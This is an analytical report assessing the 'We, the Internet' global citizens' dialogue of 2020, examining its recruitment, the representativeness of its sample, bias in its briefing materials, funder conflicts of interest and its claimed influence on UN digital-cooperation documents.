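# How well did We, the Internet work as public deliberation on AI governance? Assessments and criticisms

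## What We, the Internet did and why its supporters value it

We, the Internet is an international project in which members of the public discuss how the internet should develop and who should govern it. Missions Publiques, a French agency that has organised public participation in policy since 1998, started it in 2017. At the largest event, in October 2020, about 5,500 people in some 70 countries discussed personal data, disinformation, artificial intelligence and internet governance. In each country a local organisation, the national partner, recruited participants and ran this citizens' dialogue from a common script.

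The method rests on deliberation, in which people receive information and hear other views before giving their own. McCarthy, Mahony and colleagues, in *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science*, trace the idea to Aristotle and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They say that deliberation produces informed opinions that swing and polarise less than opinions gathered in other ways. Organisers often choose participants by lottery, known as sortition, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Without a lottery, the people who turn up tend to be those who already care about the subject. Digital Watch's *Global citizens’ debate on the future of internet* (2019), an account of an early presentation of the project, describes the participants as randomly selected, though in 2020 the national partners combined random invitations with social media and street recruiters.

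### From pilots to 70 countries

Missions Publiques launched the project at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Geneva, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. The IGF is the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy and makes no binding decisions. The agency had worked at this scale before. *Global Citizens’ Dialogue*, a promotional leaflet for We, the Internet, lists its debate for the COP21 climate summit, with 10,000 participants in 76 countries.

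Partners held pilot discussions in 12 places in 2018, including Ghana, Japan and a Rohingya refugee camp. Five workshops of about 100 people each followed in 2019, in Rwanda, Japan, Germany, Brazil and a refugee camp in Bangladesh. They covered disinformation, digital identity and internet governance.

Sources give different targets for 2020. Participedia gives more than 100 countries and 10,000 people, while the leaflet gives more than 120 countries and 20,000 people, all meeting face to face. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020), a session description from before the event, the organisers committed to a far smaller target of at least 50 dialogues on 10 October. The turnout of 5,500 was a little over half of Participedia's target and about a quarter of the leaflet's.

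Much of the shortfall came from the pandemic. McCarthy and colleagues explain that Missions Publiques had planned to hold the dialogue face to face on 6 June 2020 and had to move it to October. A separate discussion among people involved in internet policy went ahead online in June. By October some countries could meet in person and others could not. In Portugal 86 people took part over Zoom on 7, 8 and 10 October, according to ICS-ULisboa's *Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of Internet*. The American dialogue was on 24 and 25 October, and a few countries had still not held theirs when the organisers presented first results on 4 November. The discussions were therefore spread over several weeks, although Missions Publiques' project page, *We, the Internet*, says they took place on one single day, which had been the plan.

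Sources also differ slightly on the number of countries. The project page gives more than 80, and Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020) gives 77.

### A day of dialogue, with the data session as an example

The day consisted of up to nine sessions, most of which followed the same format. A short video in the local language gave background and presented contrasting views through interviews with experts and ordinary people. Participants then discussed the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and in some sessions they also completed a group exercise. At the end, each person filled in a questionnaire alone. Twenty-four countries added a session on a subject of their own.

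In the United States, the organisers fitted eight sessions into two four-hour afternoons, with participants in groups of six to eight, according to *We the Internet*, a page from the American partner, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. Allowing for breaks, that left less than an hour for each session.

In the group exercise on disinformation, for example, each table received a list of six kinds of remedy, including education, new laws and human or technical checks on content. Participants then judged how urgent and how useful each remedy would be if public bodies, companies or civil society carried it out, and education came first.

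In the data session, participants considered the advantages and drawbacks of living in a society that collects and uses more and more data. Afterwards, 50% called this equally an opportunity and a threat, and 25% called it more an opportunity than a threat. Participants also answered a question about who should control the collection and use of data. Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future*, a write-up of the preliminary results, reports that 58% wanted to make such decisions themselves, including whether to sell their data. Another 22% wanted a right to access and use data about themselves, and over 15% thought data collection should stop altogether.

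The agency interprets respondents' answers about whether data is an opportunity or a threat as a positive view of data. That interpretation is generous, since half of the respondents chose the middle option and the write-up omits the share who saw data mainly as a threat.

Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques, who leads the project, also put the same question to the audience at his Internet Governance Forum presentation in November. He said, according to the forum's transcript, that they answered much as the participants had. Vergne took this as a sign that everyone still needs to learn about data. It could just as well mean that the session of video and discussion had done little to change participants' views on the question. Answers from before the session would help show which reading is right, but the organisers presented none.

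The answers also come from only some of the respondents. Tazi, Gakhal and Lacelle-Webster (2020), in *We, the internet*, count 5,708 unique respondents but only 3,513 to 4,503 answers in the quantitative results. If that range reflects different questions, a typical percentage leaves out between about a fifth and nearly two fifths of the respondents. The group work also produced records of 3,123 discussions.

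### The supporters' case

Supporters made most of their arguments for the dialogue at that IGF session. Every speaker there had run, funded or otherwise backed the project, so the session is a good source of arguments in its favor but not of criticism.

Vergne argues that policymakers need to hear what people think after they have received information and argued with strangers, as participants in the dialogue did. An opinion poll on who should control digital data would collect answers from many people who have never thought about the question. The response of Simon Kreye, from the German Foreign Office, gives the argument some support. Kreye said he would not have expected participants to put education first among the remedies for disinformation, because it had seemed to him too soft an answer. Without a poll to compare, it is impossible to say whether one would have shown the same result.

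Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and a vice-president of Google, admitted that he first thought Vergne must be out of his mind to ask the whole world about the internet. He changed his mind partly because participants were also learning how the internet works and which policies were in dispute, which he thought "as valuable of a contribution as getting the information back". On this view the day is worth holding even if no government reads the results. But 5,500 people, though a large number for a survey, is a tiny one for a programme of worldwide public education.

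Most participants wanted to decide for themselves what happens to their data, but Cerf pointed out that hardly anyone would tolerate a request for permission each time a service shared some of it. He suggested letting people set their preferences once. The 58% figure doesn't show which of these arrangements participants would prefer.

Livia Walpen, of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, valued the dialogues because, she said, debates on digital governance need the informed opinions of ordinary people everywhere, particularly in the Global South. She added that people can take a meaningful part in such an abstract subject only if someone first helps them understand it. She wanted the dialogues to become a permanent feature of the IGF, perhaps as a smaller annual event with a representative selection of citizens. Among the participants, who had just spent a day or more at a dialogue,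 87% thought citizens' dialogues should become a normal part of decisions on the internet.

Advocates still cite the project as an example. Democracy Without Borders, writing about a coalition for citizens' assemblies at the 2025 Paris AI summit, includes it among the processes that show how good such assemblies' results can be.

The most persuasive part of the case for We, the Internet is that it included people whom internet policy usually misses. Raquel Gatto, of the Brazilian national partner, told the IGF session that some participants in Brazil had travelled for hours, a few of them by boat, to reach a church or public centre with a connection. Their presence led the Brazilian groups to raise access, alongside education and law, as part of the answer to disinformation, because someone who gets only a few minutes of connection has no time to check facts before sharing a story. A panel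 of well-connected people seems unlikely to have raised this by itself.

The organisers' favourite example is the 2018 pilot in the Rohingya camp. Faheem Hussain, a researcher at Arizona State University and a fellow of Missions Publiques, ran the pilot and describes it in Missions Publiques' *Breaking down power dynamics in a refugee camp*. The authorities had barred the refugees from the internet. Hussain's team translated the material into Bengali, which is not the refugees' own language, and did everything else by word of mouth. He could not approach the women until his wife joined the team and other women agreed to help translate. One elderly woman then told him that the internet meant a way to find and punish the men who had harassed her daughters.

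Hussain is franker about the limits of this work than the agency's promotional material is. He says that visitors who arrive with Western words and ideals bring power with them, and that he would now spend longer building trust and would settle the questions and methods together with the refugees. According to the Digital Watch report on the 2019 workshops, participants in the refugee camp were unwilling to put much in writing, and the same protocol gives different results under different political conditions. This is a problem for a project whose global percentages come from one script and one set of questionnaires. The camp pilot is good evidence that a determined organiser can reach people whom nobody else consults, but it took place two years before the October dialogue and cannot show how well organisers in the 70 countries did so.

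### What participants said they had learned

Cerf's argument depends on people having learned something, and the organisers have published several figures in support. They answer different questions.

At the end of the data session, 66% of participants said their understanding of data had improved, 53.9% said they would share less data in future, and 23.2% said they would carry on as before.

Two more results come from the session on disinformation. Vergne told the IGF that almost 80% of participants would be more cautious about what they see and read online. The agency's write-up of the same presentation gives the share as 83% and includes what people hear or share. Both figures probably come from the same question. Some countries had not finished their dialogues, so late answers may explain the difference, but Missions Publiques does not say. Gatto said about 70% of participants in Brazil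 were willing to change their behaviour over disinformation.

The largest figure came later, in a 2023 note from Missions Publiques inviting partners to join a new round. *The Global Citizens’ Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse* reports that 98% of participants changed their behaviour and said they grew from the experience. This sentence appears among endorsements from supporters, combines two separate claims and doesn't include the survey question. It is also hard to reconcile with the 23.2% who intended to keep handling their data as before. Counting everyone who promised any change in any session, or who merely enjoyed the day, might produce a figure near 98%, but the note gives no such explanation. Until Missions Publiques provides the question, the figure is too uncertain to rely on.

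The better-documented figures share a weakness, which is that they are based on what participants said about their own understanding and intentions at the end of a session. Someone who has just spent an hour on the dangers of disinformation can easily promise to be more cautious, and the organisers have published no follow-up showing who kept that promise. More caution isn't always a gain either, since a person who becomes warier of everything will also trust accurate reporting less.

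The dialogue's own results are a reason to distrust participants' self-assessments. Only 36% of participants felt exposed or very exposed to disinformation, while 57.9% thought that people in their country were. Unless the participants were unusually well protected, many of them underestimated their own exposure.

Participants may still have learned something. In Missions Publiques' *They took a seat at the table. What did they think?*, Suzanne, a 62-year-old from Ireland who works in human resources, says that she had never really thought about digital identity before the dialogue and now views her use of social media differently. The organisers chose which participants to feature, but there is little reason to doubt her. *Internet governance with and for citizens* (Tazi, 2021) makes a claim of about the right strength, that deliberation has the potential to start a change in behaviour.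 Maria Tazi is the agency's communication manager, and her wording is much more careful than the 98% figure that followed.

### The evidence on the project

The organisers of the October dialogue wrote most of the material available for judging it. The main document is the results report from Missions Publiques. Participedia's long entry records criticisms, but eleven of its twelve references lead to Missions Publiques and the twelfth to the American national partner. Tazi is one of the three contributors to Participedia's shorter entry. The IGF transcript records supporters' comments on preliminary figures, and Missions Publiques itself reported on the follow-up sessions a year later, for example in the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet governance, with and for the citizens* (2021). National partners have also written accounts of their own dialogues, such as the Portuguese one.

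The only academic study is by McCarthy and colleagues, published in the proceedings of a 2021 information systems conference. Two of its five authors worked for Missions Publiques. It covers only the June stakeholder discussion, where 97 people answered the survey, and leaves the October dialogue for later research.

The organisers promised in their leaflet to assess the project's impact with an evaluation before and after the event. No such evaluation has come to light, nor has an independent one of the October dialogue. One may exist, perhaps in the language of one of the 70 countries, but none of the sources named here mentions it.

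## Who took part and what they were told

Without an independent evaluation, the best evidence of the October dialogue's quality is how the organisers recruited participants and what they gave them to read, watch and answer.

Missions Publiques gave every national partner the same recruitment criteria: age, gender, education, occupation, place of residence and internet access. Partners could add criteria that mattered in their country, such as ethnicity or religion, and then wrote a recruitment strategy for Missions Publiques to review. According to Tazi and colleagues, most partners used a mix of methods. They contacted people through their networks and social media and mailed invitation letters at random. Some sent recruiters into the street, and some worked with telecommunications companies so that people without a connection could join online.

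In the United States, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes took online applications from adults who lived within 50 miles of one of five places, including Boston and Phoenix. It offered a $75 gift card to those who attended both afternoons. It asked local organisations to attract enough applicants for each to choose 12 to 16 people, with attention to age, ethnicity, income and connectivity. This can produce a varied group, and the payment may attract people with no special interest in the subject. But applicants had to notice the event and fill in a web form, so the method was poorly suited to finding people who are not online.

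Missions Publiques mentioned in its 2023 note that many national partners were chapters of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. A chapter recruiting through its own networks will probably find people who already follow internet policy.

### Diverse or representative?

A group is diverse if it contains many kinds of people. To be statistically representative, it must also contain them in the right proportions, so that the share of the group holding an opinion fairly estimates the share in the population. These aims can conflict, because an organiser who makes a special effort to include refugees makes the group more diverse but less representative, unless someone weights the answers afterwards.

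The organisers mostly claimed that the participants were diverse. Their stated aim was to reflect each country's diversity, with special attention to minorities and people without internet access. Presenting the results in November, Vergne told the audience that they were "not an opinion poll", according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF16 Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020). In the Forum's *Event 84 Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2021), an organiser began to say that the project selects people randomly, then correctly changed this to say that it selects groups to represent their country's diversity.

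The organisers were less careful in reporting the results. Missions Publiques reported that 50% of "citizens in the world" saw data as equally an opportunity and a threat. On Participedia, Tazi and colleagues list the recruitment as both "Open to All" and "Random Sample". In 2019, Digital Watch described the project's method as deliberative polling, which requires a random sample and surveys before and after the discussion. A reader who saw these descriptions could easily mistake the percentages for estimates of world opinion.

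### The sample

Participedia reports that 39% of participants were under 25, 26.5% were 25 to 34, 14.4% were 35 to 44 and 8.9% were 45 to 54, which leaves about 11% aged 55 or older. Women made up 51.9%. Students or pupils accounted for 38%, according to Tazi and colleagues, and the most common occupations were white-collar jobs and self-employment.

Compared with the world's population aged 15 and over, the dialogue had nearly twice as many people under 25 as it should have had, and less than half as many aged 55 or older. About 21% of that population was under 25 and about 25% was 55 or older. The dialogue's share of young people looks right only when compared with the whole world population, about 41% of which was under 25 according to United Nations estimates for 2020. That figure includes children under 15, who were a quarter of the world's population but can hardly have been a quarter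 of the participants. Some minors probably did take part, since the organisers counted "pupils", although the American dialogue admitted only adults.

Participedia acknowledges that younger, educated people were overrepresented. It also reports that organisers in multilingual countries other than Canada often used only the dominant language. Someone who mainly spoke a minority language could hardly have taken part in those cases, even if a recruiter had found them.

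The regional figures differ more from the world's population. Tazi and colleagues say at least 600 participants came from each of the UN's five regional groups. Similar numbers from each region are useful for comparing regions, but they make a poor global average. The table compares each group's share of participants, from Participedia, with its approximate share of the world's population, summed from the UN's 2020 estimates for its countries.

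| UN regional group | Participants | World population, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25.1% | about 8% |
| Africa | 23.4% | about 17% |
| Asia-Pacific | 19.4% | about 58% |
| Eastern Europe | 16.3% | about 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 15.7% | about 12% |

Weighting regions by population can turn a majority into a minority. Suppose that 30% of participants in Asia-Pacific support a new rule and 60% of participants elsewhere do. Support is 54% if every participant counts equally, but 43% if the regions are weighted by population.

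Real differences between countries may have been large. Gatto told the Internet Governance Forum that over 55% of Brazilian respondents saw the internet as more of an opportunity than a threat. If she meant the question about data, for which Vergne had just reported a global figure of 25%, the Brazilian share was more than twice the global share.

Weighting would have improved the global percentages, but it cannot correct for who took part within a region. If most of the Asia-Pacific participants were students, weighting would make those students count three times as much. It also cannot correct for differences in how partners recruited participants. Participedia notes that strategies varied between countries, and the global percentages combine all the answers.

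### Would a lottery have been better?

Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto, who study public participation, give good reasons to doubt that choosing participants by lottery everywhere would have made the dialogue representative. In DemocracySpot's *How representative is it really?*, they point out that most assemblies chosen by lottery have around 70 members or fewer, while national surveys usually have more than 1,000 respondents.

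Quotas do not solve the problem. Five ethnic groups, five age bands, five income bands, five regions and two genders make 1,250 combinations, so organisers would need 1,250 people to have one of each. The lists from which organisers draw names are also incomplete, and most people decline the invitation. For a British citizens' assembly on Brexit in 2017, 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted were willing to take part. Peixoto and Spada link this high rate to the controversial subject. Elsewhere the rate is sometimes below 10%.

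Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, add that group effects make it harder to treat an assembly's conclusions as the public's. Participants change their minds partly because of whom they happen to meet, so even a perfectly representative sample might reach a different conclusion if its members were grouped differently. The research note *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* also cites small samples and refusals to take part, and examines whether the resulting lack of representativeness leads citizens to reject such assemblies.

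All this is a fair reply to anyone who says that We, the Internet should have been more like a citizens' assembly of 100 people, but it gives much less support to the global percentages. The quantitative results already included a large number of answers (at least 3,513), and recruiting more people in the same way would have reproduced the same biases.

Peixoto and Spada would still keep the lottery, but for a different reason. A lottery makes it hard for an organised group to take over a discussion. They cite an online forum where the Obama White House let the public submit and vote on questions. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that favoured it. There is no sign that anyone organised such a campaign in October 2020, but an open call on social media offers little protection against one.

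They also argue that the apparent effect of a lottery may come from the money organisers spend on finding people. DemocracySpot cites the one study they know of that compares random and open invitations in otherwise similar processes. It found little difference in inclusiveness. If that holds more widely, paying for data connections and sending recruiters into the street may have done more to make We, the Internet inclusive than a lottery would have.

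### The briefing and the videos

Participants could prepare with a written briefing. *Balanced Information Briefing* (Horejsova, Borg Psaila et al., 2020), the long English version, runs to 42 pages. Its lead authors included specialists from DiploFoundation, which works on internet policy, and from a German media research institute. They told readers not to worry if it was too long, because there would be a summary on the day of the event. Many participants probably relied on that summary and the videos.

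Much of the briefing is balanced, as its title suggests. For example, it describes both targeted advertising and disaster relief as uses of personal data, and reports the arguments for and against mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It also offers five ways to think about data: as property, as labour, as a reflection of ourselves, as infrastructure and as toxic waste. The American organisers included all but toxic waste, the only plainly negative one, in their slides, We, the Internet's *Welcome to the Global Citizens' Dialogue on the future of Internet* (2020). They may just have wanted a shorter slide, but participants then had to say whether data was more an opportunity or a threat.

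The chapter on disinformation is less balanced. Horejsova and colleagues state flatly that deleting problematic content "is not the best solution", and they write that big social media companies have "successfully started" to act against coordinated fake accounts. Facebook and Google sat on the project's Advisory Board, though there is no evidence that either company influenced these lines. The chapter's writers also ask why not focus on teaching citizens to recognise disinformation, and they mention no drawbacks. Participants later ranked education first among the remedies, which surprised Kreye but is less surprising given how the briefing presented it.

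The videos presented contrasting views, according to Participedia. Someone still had to choose those views, and people new to a subject can notice a biased tone more easily than a missing argument.

Tazi and colleagues call the 3,123 group discussions the most relevant unit of count because they reflect collective judgement, but a table's record can look like agreement when two confident people did most of the talking. The records are also not independent of one another. In groups of about seven, 5,708 people would fill about 815 tables, so each table would have contributed about four records.

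Even surveys before and after the discussion would have been hard to interpret. If trust in the internet had risen from 40% to 60% during the day, participants might have learned how the internet works and found less to fear. The materials might also have encouraged trust, since the briefing describes the internet as "a tremendous opportunity for humanity". The percentage could even have risen without anyone changing their mind. If 24 of 60 people trusted the internet in the first survey and 20 of the others left before the second, the same 24 would be 60% of the 40 who remained.

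Comparing each person's two answers would settle whether dropouts explain the rise. A control group of similar people who did not attend, like those Meta later used in its Community Forums, would show how much of the change came from attending. The organisers would also need to give different groups different materials to tell how much of that change came from learning and how much from the way the materials framed the issues.

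### The session on artificial intelligence

In the United States, the sessions on AI and data were the longest, at 90 minutes each. The AI slides from We, the Internet start with familiar uses such as speech recognition, email filters and job applicant screening. They then explain machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. They also describe its risks, including discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. Groups then discussed eleven policy recommendations from a draft text for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. A group that spent the whole 90 minutes on these would have had about eight minutes for each.

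Horejsova and colleagues set aside general AI, meaning systems that could do any intellectual task a person can, as "more science fiction than reality". They told participants that AI could solve only very well defined problems. This kept the chapter to a manageable nine pages, but it also makes the results of little use on general-purpose models, which now dominate debates on AI policy.

The chapter ends with three discussion questions. One is "Do you feel like using AI and ML [machine learning] from tomorrow on?" This presents AI as a product that people can choose whether to use, but the same chapter describes employers using it to sort applications, which applicants have no choice about. Another question is about people's hopes and fears for "this groundbreaking technology". Including both hopes and fears is fair, but the word "groundbreaking" favours AI.

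The remaining question, "Which policies should be prioritized?", assumes that all eleven recommendations are worth having. Few people would oppose "Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI Systems", and the slides mention no drawbacks to it. The slides also don't offer the option of banning a particular use of AI. The eleventh recommendation combines responsibility for AI decisions, punishment for harm, the right to have personal data deleted and a "commons approach" to data. A participant who wanted companies to answer for harm but objected to pooling data could not express that by ranking the recommendation. These were prompts for discussion, and the individual questionnaire may have used better wording.

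Participants' main conclusion about AI was that they did not know enough about it. Missions Publiques reports in its 2023 note that they felt unable to have an informed discussion and wanted more dialogues on the subject. They thought companies and governments had the same problem. They also wanted AI governance to involve citizens and leave nobody out. When asked at what level decisions should be made, 72% chose the global level for AI, compared with 66% for internet governance and 64% for access, according to Missions Publiques.

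The admission of ignorance is arguably a sound public judgement. Asking to learn more before deciding is more sensible than picking a poll answer at random, and it is useful for governments to know that people feel unprepared.

Deliberation is supposed to turn vague opinions into informed ones, but participants said this one had not. Participedia adds that they contributed less on AI than on easier subjects. Missions Publiques partly accepts the criticism in its 2023 note, which says the experience showed that citizens need more time for complex topics. Both readings can be true, but the evidence for a shortage of time is stronger because it includes the organisers' own verdict.

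The requests for more dialogue and for global decisions also resemble what participants had just read. Horejsova and colleagues wrote that discussions including all stakeholders were "highly needed" and that a coherent approach could work better than a patchwork of national ones. The American slides repeated the call for discussion and added, "This is why your input is crucial." Participants may well have reached the same views without reading this material, but the results cannot confirm that.

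### The 87% who wanted more dialogues

Vergne told the Internet Governance Forum that 87% of participants supported making citizens' dialogues a "normal" part of internet policy. That support looks solid among the participants. Even if only 3,513 of the 5,708 respondents answered the question, and everyone who skipped it was opposed, about 54% would still have been in favour.

The figure is weak evidence of what the wider public wants. People who think such events are a waste of time mostly stayed away, and anyone who lost patience during the day may have left before the question was asked. The question is also vague, since "normal" could mean an annual consultation or a formal role in decisions.

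In the briefing, Horejsova and colleagues had also argued for the answer. They congratulated participants on joining "the largest ever citizen deliberation of history" and promised that decision-makers would "see the power of including you in the discussion". They ended by explaining why citizens should have a say, but did not mention the cost of such events or the objection that elected governments already represent citizens.

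Other organisers have been more cautious about who answers. *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, an account by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French public council, of an online consultation with 6,122 respondents, draws attention to "community bias" in the results. Missions Publiques could have added a similar warning to the 87% figure. Better still, it could have asked some of the people who declined the invitation the same question.

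## Who paid for the dialogue and whether it influenced policy

The organisations that supported We, the Internet also helped to decide what participants would discuss. According to the results report, as quoted by Participedia, an Advisory Board gave the project its main direction, identified the key topics and agreed on "the core controversies to deal with". The board also supported the project financially and in kind. Its members included Google, Facebook, the Wikimedia Foundation (the charity behind Wikipedia), the World Economic Forum, the Internet Society, the German Federal Foreign Office, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. Its chair was Lynn St. Amour, who had earlier chaired the group that plans the IGF.

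According to McCarthy and colleagues, the scientific committee's members came from the same group of strategic partners as the funders. This may have made the committee less likely to object if a funder had wanted to drop an awkward question, though the partners also included research bodies such as the WZB in Berlin and Arizona State University.

### The missing sums

Missions Publiques raised the money and published its partners' names, but no total budget or figure for any partner's contribution has turned up. National partners' pages give only hints. ICS-ULisboa lists the Portuguese dialogue as financed and names Missions Publiques, which suggests that the agency passed money on to at least some partners. Anka Youth NGO's *WTI-Global Citizens’ Dialogue Results* credits the Council of Europe with funding, but it is unclear whether this was for the whole project or only for Anka's own event.

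The sums affect how much pressure a board member could apply. A threat to leave is more serious from a company that supplies half the budget than from one that lends a few hours of staff time. Nobody outside the project can tell how much Google or Facebook contributed.

### Could the funders have shaped the results?

A funder can shape a dialogue's results by influencing which options participants are offered. For example, a questionnaire on disinformation might list education, fact-checking and better moderation as remedies, but not a ban on targeted advertising. Even if participants answered honestly and the organisers counted correctly, the results would show no support for a ban that could hurt a company dependent on advertising.

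Participants supported multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and others share decisions. Vergne told the Internet Governance Forum (2021) that more than half of participants supported a role in internet decisions for each type of actor on the list. Two of the project's backers, Facebook and the Swiss government, also favoured this approach. Facebook's Erlingur Erlingsson had welcomed the result a year earlier, calling multistakeholderism "one of the good isms" and saying the outcome fitted the company's approach. Walpen said it clearly confirmed the approach that she and the Swiss government favoured.

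The question made agreement easy because participants could include every actor without deciding how much power each should have. Someone who wants governments to write strict rules after consulting companies and someone who wants companies to have a veto would both say that companies should take part. The briefing had already told participants that discussions among all stakeholders were badly needed, and the American organisers allowed only 50 minutes for the session on governance. Even without company funding, the finding would be weak evidence for any particular division of power.

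Participants also gave answers that neither Google nor Facebook can have wanted. Some wanted data collection to stop. They ranked researchers and academics first (79%) and the private sector last when asked who should have more power in policymaking, according to Missions Publiques. On speech, 43% chose controls to protect people from harm, with the same rules in public and private spaces, and only 19% wanted no restrictions. A board intent on protecting the platforms would probably have kept some of these options off the questionnaire.

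Other results that look bad for the companies were easier for them to accept. Participants wanted control over their own data, and Cerf could answer that Google already had a privacy dashboard where users could control and delete the data it held. Erlingsson said Facebook favoured collaborative regulation and agreed that companies should not decide the rules alone. The agency's write-up of the preliminary results does not mention breaking up large platforms or banning targeted advertising, which would have been harder for both companies to discuss. However, the write-up covers only some of the questions, so the full questionnaire may have raised these subjects.

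The board's mixed membership is some protection against bias, because no single company controlled the board, whereas Meta commissions its own Community Forums. Wikimedia doesn't sell advertising, and the German government has different interests from Google. But a mixed board only protects against bias on questions where its members disagree. Multistakeholder governance gives all of them a say in decisions, so none had an obvious reason to ask for a tougher question about it.

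Governments on the board had interests too. Kreye told the Internet Governance Forum that the German Foreign Office joined because of disinformation, which it regards as a possible tool of foreign interference. He then took participants' belief that other people were more exposed to disinformation than they were as confirmation that it crosses borders, though that belief is not evidence of where disinformation comes from. This is a clearer example of a backer finding its own position in the data than anything the companies' representatives said. It doesn't show that the ministry put the subject on the agenda, and the 2019 workshops had covered disinformation at around the time the ministry joined.

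The conflict of interest is real, but there is no documented case of a funder removing a question, rewording an option or suppressing a result. Missions Publiques could largely settle whether this happened by publishing the minutes of the board's meetings and the successive drafts of the questionnaire.

### The June stakeholder dialogue

The organisers' claims of influence at the United Nations depend mostly on the June 2020 stakeholder dialogue, a smaller event, rather than the October dialogue with the general public.

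The dialogue grew out of a UN process. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In June 2019 the panel proposed three models for governing digital technology internationally. The first was a stronger Internet Governance Forum (IGF), known as IGF Plus. The second, distributed co-governance, would rely on a loose network of specialised groups. The third, a digital commons architecture, would focus on developing shared norms.

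Missions Publiques held four three-hour online sessions on 5 and 6 June 2020 to discuss these models. McCarthy and colleagues report that participants came from more than 80 countries and received reading material beforehand. They talked in small groups in English, French or Spanish, with a facilitator and a note-taker. Anyone could register, with or without expertise. Tazi puts the attendance at 300, so the 97 people who answered the survey were about a third of participants.

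Participants wanted more money to bring people from the Global South to IGF meetings, clearer rules for choosing members of IGF bodies, and public tracking of funds. About 60% thought the IGF's existing trust fund was useful and needed to grow. If that figure comes from the survey, it represents about 58 people.

McCarthy and colleagues describe usefully how the dialogue worked, but their paper is poor evidence of its effects. Two of the authors are from Missions Publiques, and the transcript of the 2021 forum shows that the lead author, Stephen McCarthy, was one of the project's partners in Ireland and ran the citizens' dialogue in Dublin. They conclude that the project has shown that open dialogues can create impact in politics, but they also write that the impact on internet governance was outside their scope. The second statement is more accurate, because they trace no decision back to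 the dialogue.

The German Foreign Office reportedly "approved and disseminated" the results. The ministry also sat on the project's board and helped lead the consultation that received the findings as the next step in the UN process. This doesn't mean that it altered anything, and its approval may have been a formality, but an outside reader would want to know what it could have refused to approve.

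### Which dialogue could have influenced which UN document

Missions Publiques' largest claim, made in its 2023 note, is that the Secretary-General's office incorporated the results of the 2020 dialogue into the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, his plan for acting on the panel's recommendations. The dates make this very doubtful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The High-level Panel publishes its report |
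| 29 May 2020 | Date on the text of the Roadmap |
| 5–6 June 2020 | Stakeholder dialogue |
| 11 June 2020 | The Secretary-General issues the Roadmap |
| 20 July 2020 | Draft of the German–Emirati options paper |
| 3 September 2020 | The Secretary-General receives the options paper |
| October 2020 | Citizens' dialogue |
| 4 November 2020 | Organisers present the first results at the IGF |

The Secretary-General issued the plan on 11 June, according to the United Nations' web page *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. The citizens' dialogue took place four months later, so it cannot have influenced the plan. The stakeholder dialogue took place five days before publication, but the text itself, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), is dated 29 May, a week before that dialogue began. The dialogue could still have prompted a late edit, but the passages on internet governance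 mention neither Missions Publiques nor its dialogue, and they describe the discussions on the three models as still going on.

Earlier work by Missions Publiques, such as the 2019 workshops, could have reached the drafters, but the agency's claim is about 2020. McCarthy and colleagues write more carefully that the results would feed into the Roadmap process, which continued after June, and that the results were "well aligned" with the Roadmap. However, the two could be aligned because both draw on the same panel report.

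The agency also claims on its project page that the stakeholder dialogues fed into the High-level Panel's report, but the panel had published that report a year earlier.

The options paper is a much better case. The Secretary-General's office had asked Germany and the United Arab Emirates to consult widely on the three models, and the two governments presented their paper to him on 3 September 2020, according to EuroDIG (2020), a European forum on internet governance. The annex to the July draft, *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, 2020), lists the discussion that Missions Publiques convened alongside discussions at the 2019 IGF, meetings with African and Arab states and more than 30 written contributions.

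At the November IGF session, Vergne put the headings of the options paper next to those of the stakeholder dialogue's report and asked the audience to guess which was which. He called the resemblance one of the proofs that informed discussion can be valuable for global governance. Similar headings are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone discussing the panel's three models would probably bring up inclusion, leadership and funding.

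But the resemblance goes beyond headings. McCarthy and colleagues report that participants suggested a "two-step approach", in which technical and policy specialists discuss a problem separately and then develop joint solutions. The same suggestion appears in the options paper in nearly the same words, as does a request for a channel between national internet forums and a proposed "policy incubator", a body that would prepare ideas for regulation. McCarthy and colleagues published in January 2021 and could have borrowed the wording from the two governments, but they attribute the ideas to participants, so the options paper more likely drew on the dialogue's report.

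Most of these close matches are in the options paper's lists of additional suggestions "for further discussion and elaboration", below the proposals with wide support. A few of the participants' wishes were among the widely supported proposals, including money for people from the Global South and independent monitoring of who is represented, but many other contributors could have had the same ideas.

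The dialogue doesn't seem to have changed the main recommendation, which was to build on the IGF. The two governments write that support for this had started to emerge at the 2019 forum in Berlin. The Roadmap had already proposed a high-level leadership group before the stakeholder dialogue began. So the dialogue probably contributed some wording and several secondary ideas to a paper that offered the UN options. This modest influence came from people who had chosen to register for a discussion of internet governance. The ministry's close involvement creates the conflict of interest, but it is probably also why anyone used the results.

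### What happened to the citizens' results

There was no comparable document for the October dialogue's results to feed into. Missions Publiques handed them over at an online event for decision-makers, and the invitation lists a UN under-secretary-general and a German minister of state among the speakers (Missions Publiques, 2020). According to Participedia, it presented them to the German government and the European Commission in late 2021.

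Kreye promised in November 2020 to use the results in European debates, naming the European Action Plan on Democracy and the Digital Services Act. He expected the action plan in early December and a first draft of the law around the turn of the year, which left a few weeks for preliminary figures to affect texts that officials must have largely written already. Later negotiations on the law left more time for influence, but Missions Publiques lists no European law among the successes in its 2023 note.

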